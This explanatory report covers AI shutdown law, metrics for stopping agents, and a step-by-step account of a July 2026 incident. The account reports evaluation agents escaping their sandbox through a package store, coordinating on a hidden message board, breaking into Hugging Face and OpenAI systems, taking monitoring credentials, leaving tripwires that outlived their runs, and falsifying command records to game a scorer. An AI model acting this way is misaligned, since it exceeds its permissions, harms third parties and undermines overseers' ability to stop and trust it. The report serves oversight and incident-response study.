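Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. If software controls traffic signals, for example, simply cutting it off may be more dangerous than switching all the lights to flashing amber. The US proposals do not include the safe-state condition.

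The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, but Article 14 sets no maximum stop time. Providers must test their systems as part of risk management, and for most high-risk uses they may then certify their own compliance without an outside inspector. An amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

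A frontier model is not automatically a high-risk system, and Article 14 would not normally apply to a coding agent in a research cluster. Article 55 instead covers the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and must reduce serious risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents without undue delay. The ability to stop a model helps providers meet these duties, because they have to contain an incident to correct it, but Article 55 does not explicitly require that ability.

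Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission its closest equivalent to an emergency order. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. However, the article concerns a model's availability on the EU market, and withdrawing a model from that market doesn't necessarily halt the copies its developer runs internally.

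Companies can voluntarily use the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the harm. The table compares these with the American deadlines.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Covered incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
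| California recommendations (proposed) | Critical safety incident | 48 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

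A California Legislature (2025) committee analysis gives the SB 53 deadlines and specifies that the 24-hour report goes to law enforcement. Under most of these rules, the time starts when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to suspect it, so slow detection delays reporting the incident as well as stopping it. With the 11-day detection delay of July 2026, even a 48-hour deadline would have allowed OpenAI to file its first report 13 days after its agents reached the internet. Reporting deadlines help authorities warn other possible victims and decide whether to intervene, but an agent can do a great deal of damage before even the shortest deadline passes.

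### Are governments ready to respond?

A government order adds a second series of steps to the developer's own response. Officials have to learn of the incident, judge whether it meets the legal test, consult other departments, issue the order and check the result. The American proposals specify many of these steps but give no time for the whole sequence. Nobody can say whether it would take an hour or a week until officials rehearse it.

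The Secretary would issue orders under H.R. 9917 through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024 with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. The agency held a second that September and used the lessons in a January 2025 guide to how companies and agencies can share information voluntarily. Officials practiced deciding whom to call and what to tell them. But responders only talk through a scenario in a tabletop exercise, so the agency could not measure how long a developer takes to stop a model. The exercises also took place two years before Congress received a proposal for a shutdown order.

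Other governments are hard to compare because their formal powers indicate little about the staff available to use them. China included AI safety among the risks in its national emergency response plan in 2025, which gives officials a reason to prepare but is not evidence that they have practised halting a model. In the United Kingdom, a proposed "kill switch" amendment failed. Ministers could try to use general emergency powers, but they would have to work out during the crisis how those powers apply to an AI developer.

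## How to define and measure effective capacity

An inspector who wants to check a shutdown measure has to decide what to record. Four quantities together describe its effective capacity.

| Quantity | Definition | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to confirmed stop | Time from the system's first unauthorised act until staff have evidence that it has stopped | Minutes or hours |
| Harm before the stop takes hold | Damage the system does until it can do nothing more | Money, lost records, injuries |
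| Completeness | Share of running copies, queued tasks, credentials and side effects that the stop reaches | Percentage, preferably for each type |
| Probability of failure on demand | Chance that the measure misses its time limit or required completeness when it has to work | Percentage |

One number can't represent all four, because a measure can do well on one and badly on another. Ending a single process takes a second but may leave much else running. A combined score would need weights, such as how many minutes of delay are as bad as one missed copy, and the right weights depend on the incident. Minutes matter most when an agent is deleting files, but a missed copy may matter more when an agent is copying itself.

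A good figure for one quantity can also hide a bad figure for another. A failed stop has no stop time, so companies may leave it out of the average. A switch that works in 10 seconds half the time and fails the other half would then have an average stop time of 10 seconds.

### Time to confirmed stop

The total time, T, is the sum of the five steps in the response chain:

T = detection + recognition + decision + action + confirmation

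Each step begins when the previous one ends, so the five times add up to the total. The action step ends when every process the stop is meant to reach has halted, and the confirmation step ends when staff have evidence of this. Investigators often learn the starting point only later, from logs.

Published times usually cover one or two of these steps.

| Stated time | What it covers | What it leaves out |
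|---|---|---|
| Control Room, 35 seconds | Action, for research jobs | Detection, recognition, decision, confirmation |
| OpenAI's notification goal, 30 minutes | The start of recognition | Detection, decision, action, confirmation |
| OpenAI's pause rule, 30 minutes | Recognition and decision, for the most severe alerts | Detection, action, confirmation |
| Rollback in the Future of Life Institute's survey, 12 hours | Action, worldwide | Detection, recognition, decision, confirmation |

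A 35-second action step would take up about a third of one percent of an incident as long as OpenAI's September training run.

The slowest stops matter more than the average. Suppose a company stops 100 agents, taking 10 minutes in 95 cases and 10 hours in the other five, perhaps because the person on duty was asleep. The median is 10 minutes and the average is 39.5 minutes. If an agent needs an hour to copy a model's weights to an outside server, the company fails to prevent the theft in the five slow cases, which neither figure shows. It would be more useful to state how many stops staff confirmed within an hour and how long the slowest took.

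Adding up the median times of the separate steps is also misleading. Suppose that each of the five steps takes two minutes in 75% of incidents and an hour in the rest, and that a delay in one doesn't affect the others. The medians of two minutes add up to 10 minutes, but all five steps are quick in only 24% of incidents (0.75⁵). The median for the whole chain is 68 minutes, because the median incident includes one slow step.

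Adding up a pessimistic value for each step leads to the opposite error, overestimating the total time. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of cases finish, is 60 minutes for each of the five steps. These add up to 300 minutes, but the 95th percentile for the whole chain is 184 minutes, because the steps are rarely all slow at once. Averages add up correctly, to 82.5 minutes here, but they don't show how long the slow cases take. A company that wants the median or the 95th percentile therefore has to time whole incidents.

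### Harm before the stop takes hold

If an agent does damage at a steady rate, the harm before the stop is:

harm = damage per minute × (detection + recognition + decision + action)

This formula leaves out confirmation because a successful stop prevents further harm whether or not anyone has checked it. Damage seldom occurs at a steady rate. *Containing AI agents of chaos*, by Vallas, describes an agent at PocketOS that found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file. The agent used it to enter a live database, then wiped all the customer data and the backups in nine seconds. A mechanism that needed 35 seconds would have been too slow even if someone had ordered the stop immediately.

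Vallas, who works for the security firm Goldilock Secure, recommends physically cutting an agent's connections as soon as a tool detects a problem. At PocketOS, detection and disconnection would have had to happen within nine seconds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) states the general requirement that detection and intervention must take less time than the AI system needs for any action that affects safety. A response chain that includes a person can't meet this requirement for a nine-second deletion. A narrower credential or mandatory approval before the deletion could have prevented the loss, but these are not shutdown measures.

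Limits on an agent's permissions can also cap the harm when a stop is slow. If an agent can pay out at most £1,000 an hour and takes two and a half hours to stop, its owner can lose at most £2,500. The owner can work this out before an incident, without predicting what the agent will do. Harms of different kinds, such as a lost database and an injured patient, are harder to compare, so an incident record should list them separately.

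### Completeness and the payment agent

A hypothetical payment agent, adapted from an example in Gulf News, shows how an agent's work can continue after the agent is stopped. At 14:00, the agent changes a supplier's bank details, asks a second agent to prepare more payments and schedules a batch for midnight. It also instructs the bank to pay the supplier £40,000 at 14:10. An employee notices the wrong bank details and ends the agent's process at 14:02. At 14:03, the company's dashboard, which lists only the main agent, shows nothing running.

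| What the agent set in motion | State at 14:03 | Did the stop reach it? | What the employee still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own process | Ended | Yes | Nothing |
| The second agent | Running | No | End its process |
| The midnight batch | Scheduled | No | Delete it |
| The access token for the bank | Valid | No | Revoke it |
| The £40,000 payment | Pending at the bank | No | Ask the bank to cancel it before 14:10 |
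| The changed bank details | Saved | No | Correct them |

The stop reached one item out of six, so its completeness was 17%. If the employee also ends the second agent, deletes the batch and revokes the token, completeness rises to 67%. But the bank may still send the £40,000 at 14:10, because it accepted the instruction while the token was valid and may not check the token again. Once the bank has paid, the company can only try to recover the money. A percentage that counts every item equally doesn't show how serious a missed item is, so a report on a stop should also name the items it missed.

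The percentage is also accurate only if the list is complete. An employee who had never heard of the midnight batch would count five items and overstate the percentage. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers the shutdown of AI tests, recommends preventing agents from changing the records of agents' tasks. It also warns that stopping an agent can trigger further activity. For example, a supervising program might treat the ended process as a crash and restart it.

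The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a broader stop that also cuts an agent's network access and its link to the model, which would solve part of this problem. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" as soon as someone detects or reports an incident.

In the payment example, cutting both agents' network access at 14:02 would stop them from sending new instructions. Cutting their link to the model would also deprive them of the output they need to choose their next steps. But neither cut would cancel the payment at the bank, or the midnight batch if it sits in a separate scheduling program. Even with the NCSC's broader stop, the employee would still have a call to make before 14:10.

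How well a network cut works depends on what the agent could reach beforehand. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out the guidance's four levels of network access:

| Level | What the agent can reach | Consequence for a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | The agent may have left work almost anywhere |
| 2 | Approved destinations | The list of destinations shows where to look for remaining work |
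| 3 | Only the model's own service | Cutting one connection separates the agent from its model |
| 4 | Nothing outside its sandbox, the isolated environment where both agent and model run | There is no external connection to cut, so someone must end the processes or switch off the machine |

The consequences in the last column follow from the levels and are not part of Heaton's summary. An agent at level 4 could keep running after a network cut, but if the sandbox holds, it could not have sent an instruction to a bank. Neither could an agent at level 3, so the payment agent must run at level 1 or 2.

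The NCSC also recommends that each agent have its own identity, so that an operator can find and switch off the right one. Short-lived credentials would help because they expire even if the operator overlooks them. To confirm a shutdown, organisations need access to agents' transcripts, network traffic and other logs in near real time. The agency advises making these logs tamper-proof where possible. It plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance.

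### Evidence that nothing is still running

The usual signs that a stop has succeeded are weaker evidence than they seem. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what each sign does and does not establish.

| Sign | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges a cancellation | The service has accepted or attempted it | The underlying work finishes anyway |
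| The process ends | One process has stopped | Remote tasks, queues and schedules continue |
| The issuer revokes a token | Services that check with the issuer refuse that token | Other credentials derived from it still work, and accepted tasks go ahead |

Even all these signs together are not enough. In Zhu and Wang's example, an operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token and sees the process end. But a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a program elsewhere can still act on it. The same applies to the £40,000 payment.

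*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a form of revocation that also invalidates every credential derived from the original, including those the agent has passed to sub-agents. This would close one of the gaps in the table without relying on the agent's cooperation. It would not stop a payment that the bank has accepted and will release without another check.

Zhu and Wang's own procedure asks for evidence from every service involved:

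1. The operator lists every service through which the agent's authority could still have an effect.
2. The operator withdraws that authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
3. Each service sets up a barrier that refuses any action relying on the withdrawn authority, and accounts for what it accepted before the barrier.
4. The operator compares the messages that services sent each other with those they received.

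The comparison is necessary because there can still be work to come even when two services correctly report that they have no messages. One can report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and the other can report an empty inbox just before it receives that message.

In the payment example, the bank would place its barrier at the point where it releases money, so it would refuse the payment at 14:10. The company could then call the stop complete if the other services had also accounted for their work. If a service reported a live task, the stop would be incomplete. If the bank did not answer, the stop would be "indeterminate", and Zhu and Wang never let a timeout change that result to a success. Staff should treat an indeterminate stop as unfinished, and T keeps growing while they wait for the bank.

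In the researchers' tests, an effect the agent had already scheduled still went ahead in two runs that only cancelled a task and in one that withdrew the authority but set up no barrier. Two runs with both the withdrawal and the barrier blocked the effect, as did one with a restart and another with an outdated process. These tests show that the barrier is necessary, but they involved no outside service providers. The procedure also covers only services on the operator's list, and it can't give a positive result for a service that offers neither a barrier nor a way to check its activity.

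### Reliability

The probability of failure on demand is the number of times a measure failed divided by the number of times it had to work. A company has to define success before it can count failures. Success might require staff to confirm within an hour that every copy of the model and every queued task has stopped.

Suppose each of the five steps in the response chain succeeds in time with a probability of 0.95, given that the earlier steps did. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then:

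P(success) = P(detect) × P(recognise, given detection) × P(decide, given both) × P(act, given all three) × P(confirm, given all four) = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The chain would fail on about 23% of demands, although each step looks fairly reliable. A perfect switch would remove only the failures in the action step, raising the chain's success rate to 81%. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

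Multiplying the probabilities is correct even when failures are linked, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The result may be wrong if a company instead measures each step's overall success rate separately. If each rate is 95%, the whole chain could succeed anywhere from 75% of the time, if the failures never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. Linked failures are more dangerous among backups. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates a one-in-ten-billion chance that every safeguard in a set fails when each has a failure probability of 0.1, but this holds only if the failures are independent.

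A company can easily undercount demands, the occasions when a measure is needed. OpenAI did not notice its agents' activity for 11 days in July. A log of stop orders would have no entries for those days, even though the measure was already needed. If a company counts only the incidents it notices, its detection will appear to work every time.

Testing only the equipment can miss a failure to use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 in which a man fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Perez mentions no fault in the button, so a test of the button alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

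Safety engineers grade protective systems by safety integrity level, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes as based on the probability of failure on demand. For hardware, they can estimate this probability from random failures, such as worn-out parts. Software failures are systematic, so they recur whenever the same conditions do. A shutdown switch that can't reach one type of inference engine will fail every time an agent uses that type, however often it works on the others. A stated reliability therefore needs a description of the demands used to estimate it.

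### Three hard cases

Suppose a stop ends 999 of an agent's 1,000 running copies within 10 seconds. Its completeness is 99.9%, which may be good enough if each copy does a small, separate job. But if the remaining copy can start new ones, the company may soon face another thousand. The time to confirmed stop is also longer than 10 seconds, because it runs until staff have found and ended the last copy. If the company required every copy to stop within a minute and the last one runs longer than that, the attempt counts as a failure.

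A developer might withdraw a model worldwide because one customer's agents are attacking other companies. The withdrawal could be fast, complete and reliable, and could stop the agents before they do much harm, but it could also disable software needed by hospitals that had no part in the attacks. None of the four quantities includes harm from the withdrawal itself, so the developer should separately record how many uninvolved customers lost service.

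This kind of overreach can happen when a developer can't separate its users. In June 2026, a government order in effect required Anthropic to sort users by nationality. Anthropic could not do this, so it withdrew two models from everyone. According to *Safe AI Evaluation*, incomplete records of an agent's tasks can have the same result because they make it harder for operators to halt only the affected work.

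If a service must continue, *Safe AI Evaluation* requires a trusted replacement to take over before the agent stops. This protects the hospitals but gives the agent more time to act. A developer that can separate its customers could avoid this trade-off by cutting off the attackers at once and moving the hospitals to another model before ending their access. The law gives little guidance on this. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other AI governance documents and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully explained what must keep running during a stop, or when a stopped system may resume.

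Some shutdown measures ask an agent to stop, while others take away something it needs, such as its model. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) examines stop signals that reach an agent through web pages or tool output. Such a signal works only if the agent is disposed to accept correction, which researchers call corrigibility. *ShutdownMod* (2026) measures this disposition by giving agents a shutdown request that they can obey, postpone or refuse.

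If an agent stops because it was asked to, that counts as a successful stop, but it is poor evidence about an agent that resists. Suppose a company asks cooperative agents to stop in 100 drills and all of them do. If one in ten real demands involves an agent that ignores requests, the measure will fail on at least 10% of real demands, although it never failed in the drills. Companies should therefore record whether each stop depended on the agent's cooperation. OpenAI's Control Room relies less on cooperation because the inference engine carries out the stop.

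## The OpenAI incident of July 2026, timed step by step

OpenAI's August report on the July intrusion ends with an event log that timestamps many events to the minute. Readers can use it to work out how long steps of the response took in a real incident.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. They could fetch software only through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's research network. Agents misused the store to leave one another messages and reach the internet, then looked for help with their tasks on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says they ran commands on 41 servers there and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never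 intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to customers.

The agents gained deep access, but the known loss of customer data was fairly small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, whose names suggest a connection to hacking tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out the answers but feared that the scorer would reject them as cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for cheating, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

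### Warnings before the break-in

Agents first wrote a file to the package store on 20 April, well before July. On 12 May, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, making the store a message board. By 26 May, agents were using the store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

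The team had therefore detected the problem almost seven weeks before the break-in. But when the store failed in early July, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has not said whether the team told anyone in May.

At 20:15 on 26 June (all times in this section are in UTC), agents gained administrator access to the store. The network-scan alert followed the next day. While tracing it to ExploitGym, responders found that agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff still advised against stopping the run.

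OpenAI's package store was not one of the programs that ExploitGym gave agents to attack. The staff may still have had an innocent reason for this advice, since a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, and a team that stopped every such run would never finish a test. OpenAI has not published their reasoning, and it is unclear whether they knew about the administrator access. If they knew, the advice comes close to a refusal to use a working measure, but if they decided without that information, the failure was at least partly in recognizing what was happening. On 29 June, agents began running their own programs on the store.

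Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the internet route existed, and its later review found that sharing data through unauthorised channels became more common as training went on. A new run with the same model could have repeated the behaviour. OpenAI would have had to halt every run that could reach the store until it had repaired the store and dealt with the model's behaviour.

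Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, nearly nine days after the agents became administrators. This time they found the evidence of that access. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version online by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. The rebuild also erased the message board.

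The repair was quick, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the repair, agents reached the internet again by another route.

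The responders had treated the incident as a compromised service and closed the routes they knew about, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for a route. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the July incident. OpenAI restarted the test with the same kind of model and with tasks that nobody knew to be solvable.

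In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, it wrote "should have". The stronger wording seems justified for 27 June, when responders already knew how the agents were communicating. It's harder to judge the May team without knowing what it reported.

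### From the internet to the alert

The table covers the three weeks from when the agents returned to the internet until the last shutdown OpenAI has described. The times come from OpenAI, except the end time of the attack on Hugging Face, which comes from Hugging Face.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt store |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board |
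| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 working Hugging Face credentials that they found in public data |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private Hugging Face source code |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents become administrators of OpenAI's package store again |
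| 13 July, 14:14 | Last known action against Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks all new ExploitGym runs and tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
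| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that all work using the research model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another checkpoint from the family |

The longest delay was in detection, with 11 days and 12 hours between the agents' return to the internet and the alert. OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. Based on a later review, the company says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in.

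Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, around the start of 12 July, although no one at OpenAI had detected the attack. These runs included every central coordinator that the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why the runs ended. The cause might have been an ordinary time limit or a technical fault, and there is no evidence that anyone was responding to the agents' behaviour. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, but the remaining agents kept going for another day and a half, and agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

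OpenAI did not immediately recognise its own agents when it learned of the intrusion. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", according to OpenAI's report (quoted in Fortune, 2026). At that point OpenAI thought it might be a victim.

### Five hours and 34 minutes

The alert at 12:03 on 19 July concerned unusual use of the identities the package store used to reach other systems. Responders began to stop the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, and the agents continued to act in the meantime.

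| Time (UTC) | Since the alert | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Full control of the machine on which part of the package store ran |
| 16:35 | 4 h 32 min | A privileged program of their own in the surrounding cluster of machines |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | A new administrator account on the package store |
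| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | Control of some of the connections that ran the evaluation itself |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | The answer to one of the challenges, obtained in the intended way |

The monitoring credentials are the most worrying item for a response team, because a monitoring tool had just raised the alert. An intruder who could interfere with the tool's sensors might have been able to hide later actions. OpenAI does not describe any attempt by the agents to use these credentials against the tool. That day, the agents also became administrators of a whole cluster and set up connections that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

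OpenAI's log doesn't show how much of the 5 hours and 34 minutes went to recognizing the incident and how much to deciding on a response, because it doesn't record when anyone first read the alert, linked it to ExploitGym or ordered the stop. The company wrote that it stopped the evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert", which would mean that the investigation took most of that time. This is plausible, because the alert pointed to the package store, which many research workloads used, and responders had to find out which runs were involved before they could end them.

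This limits what a deadline could have achieved. Under the 30-minute pause rule that OpenAI adopted later, staff paged at 12:03 would have had to pause the activity by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But staff who don't yet know which activity caused an alert can meet such a deadline only by pausing a lot of unrelated work.

The timing may also have mattered. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alert of 27 June fell on a Saturday, and the outage response of 5 July fell on the Sunday of a holiday weekend. OpenAI has not said how many people were on duty on any of these days, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

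The end of the interval is also slightly uncertain. At 17:11, programs and storage that the agents had created in the cluster were deleted, and OpenAI does not identify who or what deleted them. If a responder did, containment began 26 minutes before the official time. It could also have been an agent, possibly removing its traces.

### Finishing the stop

At 17:37 responders had only begun. OpenAI gives no time for the end of the last active run, and it had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs only by some point on 20 July. In the first hours of that day, responders also had to:

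- end six programs that the agents had started in the cluster
- disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages
- remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created

The administrator account that an agent had made at 16:48 remained in place until 00:55, more than seven hours after the stop began. Anyone with its password could presumably have used it during that time, even if the agent was gone.

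Other traces had already remained after the agents that left them stopped running. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different unreleased model, found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to become administrators without repeating the earlier attack. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents left such traces deliberately, setting up automatic tripwires that sent information to the message board after their own runs had ended, so that the other agents could learn how the scorer worked.

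OpenAI then extended the shutdown from one evaluation to the models themselves. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, and the company had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the research model and models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain what was still running on 25 July if all work involving the family had stopped by 23 July. The derived models may not have counted as part of the family, or the earlier report may have been premature.

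The shutdown that staff reported on 23 July was incomplete in at least one respect. On 29 July, OpenAI found another checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) from the same family and shut it down. OpenAI calls this checkpoint "low-traffic" and does not connect it with any harm, but its discovery means that staff had an incomplete list of the family's copies when they reported the shutdown. Staff who look for heavy activity can easily miss a rarely used copy, which can still produce the same behaviour as a busy one once somebody gives it work.

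### Which step caused each delay

The next table assigns the delays to steps in the response chain. Some periods overlap because several warnings were open at once.

| Period | Length | Step | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 5 July | About 40 days | Recognition | One team's observations did not lead the heads of incident response to see the danger |
| 27 June to 5 July | About 8 days | Decision, and perhaps recognition | On-call staff advised against stopping the run |
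| 6 to 8 July | Just under 47 hours | Confirmation | OpenAI resumed the tests after closing the known routes, while the agents could still find another |
| 8 to 19 July | 11 days 12 hours | Detection | No alert led staff to the agents' renewed activity |
| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Recognition and decision | Responders had to trace the alert to its source |
| 19 to 20 July | At most 30 hours | Action | Responders had to end the runs and block new ones |
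| 20 to 29 July | About 9 days | Action and confirmation | Work on the model family continued, and staff overlooked one checkpoint |

The diagnosis depends heavily on when timing starts. A company that timed its response from the alert would report 5 hours and 34 minutes and might look for ways to investigate faster. The first stops came 11 days and 17½ hours after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and detection took up 98% of that time, which would be an argument for better monitors. But if timing starts on 26 May, the main problem is that people had already seen the behaviour and the organisation did not act on it. Better monitors could have made little difference to that, since they would have sent more warnings into the same process.

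The time is longer still if it runs to the discovery of the last checkpoint, which had been forgotten. That was 21 days after 8 July and 64 days after 26 May. The checkpoint belongs in the total if the aim was to shut down the model family, as staff had reported doing, but not if the aim was to end the attack.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face detected the same agents on its own systems, without knowing who was running them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the signals from the company's security systems to separate real threats from everyday noise. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff then closed the route the agents had used to get in, removed them from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

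The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The last took place at 14:14 on 13 July, according to an extract from its timeline that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues' analysis supports Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents' access that day. The attack on Hugging Face lasted 57 hours and 36 minutes from the first stolen secret to the last known action. OpenAI took about five times as long to begin its own effort to stop the agents after they returned to the internet.

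The comparison favours Hugging Face, but it isn't quite fair to OpenAI. Strange commands on a production server are suspicious in themselves, whereas OpenAI's responders were watching an environment where agents had been told to hack. The agents' activity had also fallen before Hugging Face shut them out, because many runs had ended on 12 July. The agents went from controlling one program to administering several clusters in under 13 hours, so 57 hours was too slow to prevent serious damage.

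The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that a severe one pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week". Its disclosure does not give the time of the first alert or when somebody read it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 57 hours the change would have saved.

During the investigation, Hugging Face staff also tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack records, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. The company now advises others to have a model they can run themselves ready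 before an incident.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not end their runs and did not know whom to ask. The Record reports that Hugging Face had referred the intrusion to law enforcement by the time OpenAI came forward. In the six days between Hugging Face's cutoff and OpenAI's first stops, agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained access to the secrets and the cluster described above.

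The two companies connected their cases almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that it was itself the attacker. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the network name of OpenAI's package store.

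If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch, and the companies had compared technical records, the name might have linked the cases that day. OpenAI would then have had two more days to stop the agents, which obtained the 956 secrets on the second of those days.

### What the outside investigators add

OpenAI's log gives the times of events but little information about how many agents a stop would have had to reach. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these ExploitGym runs. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of its first message. If responders had noticed one misbehaving agent that evening and ended its session, dozens of others would still have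 been in contact with each other.

Stopping the lead agents might not have worked either. The agent that started the board passed its research to a new agent with the same task, which then handed out hundreds of assignments. That agent delegated work to others, which delegated it again. However, the attack did lose much of its momentum when the coordinators' runs ended on 12 July. Halting all ExploitGym runs would have been simpler than finding the right agents, and OpenAI eventually ordered that halt.

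The agents' own restraint was not an effective safeguard. Some recognised the activity as wrong and left, but of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. OpenAI's summary describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if it had received official permission.

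The investigators also found that records used to confirm a stop may be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified some of the entries that show which commands they ran. These were small and obvious tests, aimed at the automatic scorer and not at human reviewers. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it observed had changed the records that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received, but neither document establishes whether they did. Resets of the agents' sandboxes also removed small parts of many transcripts.

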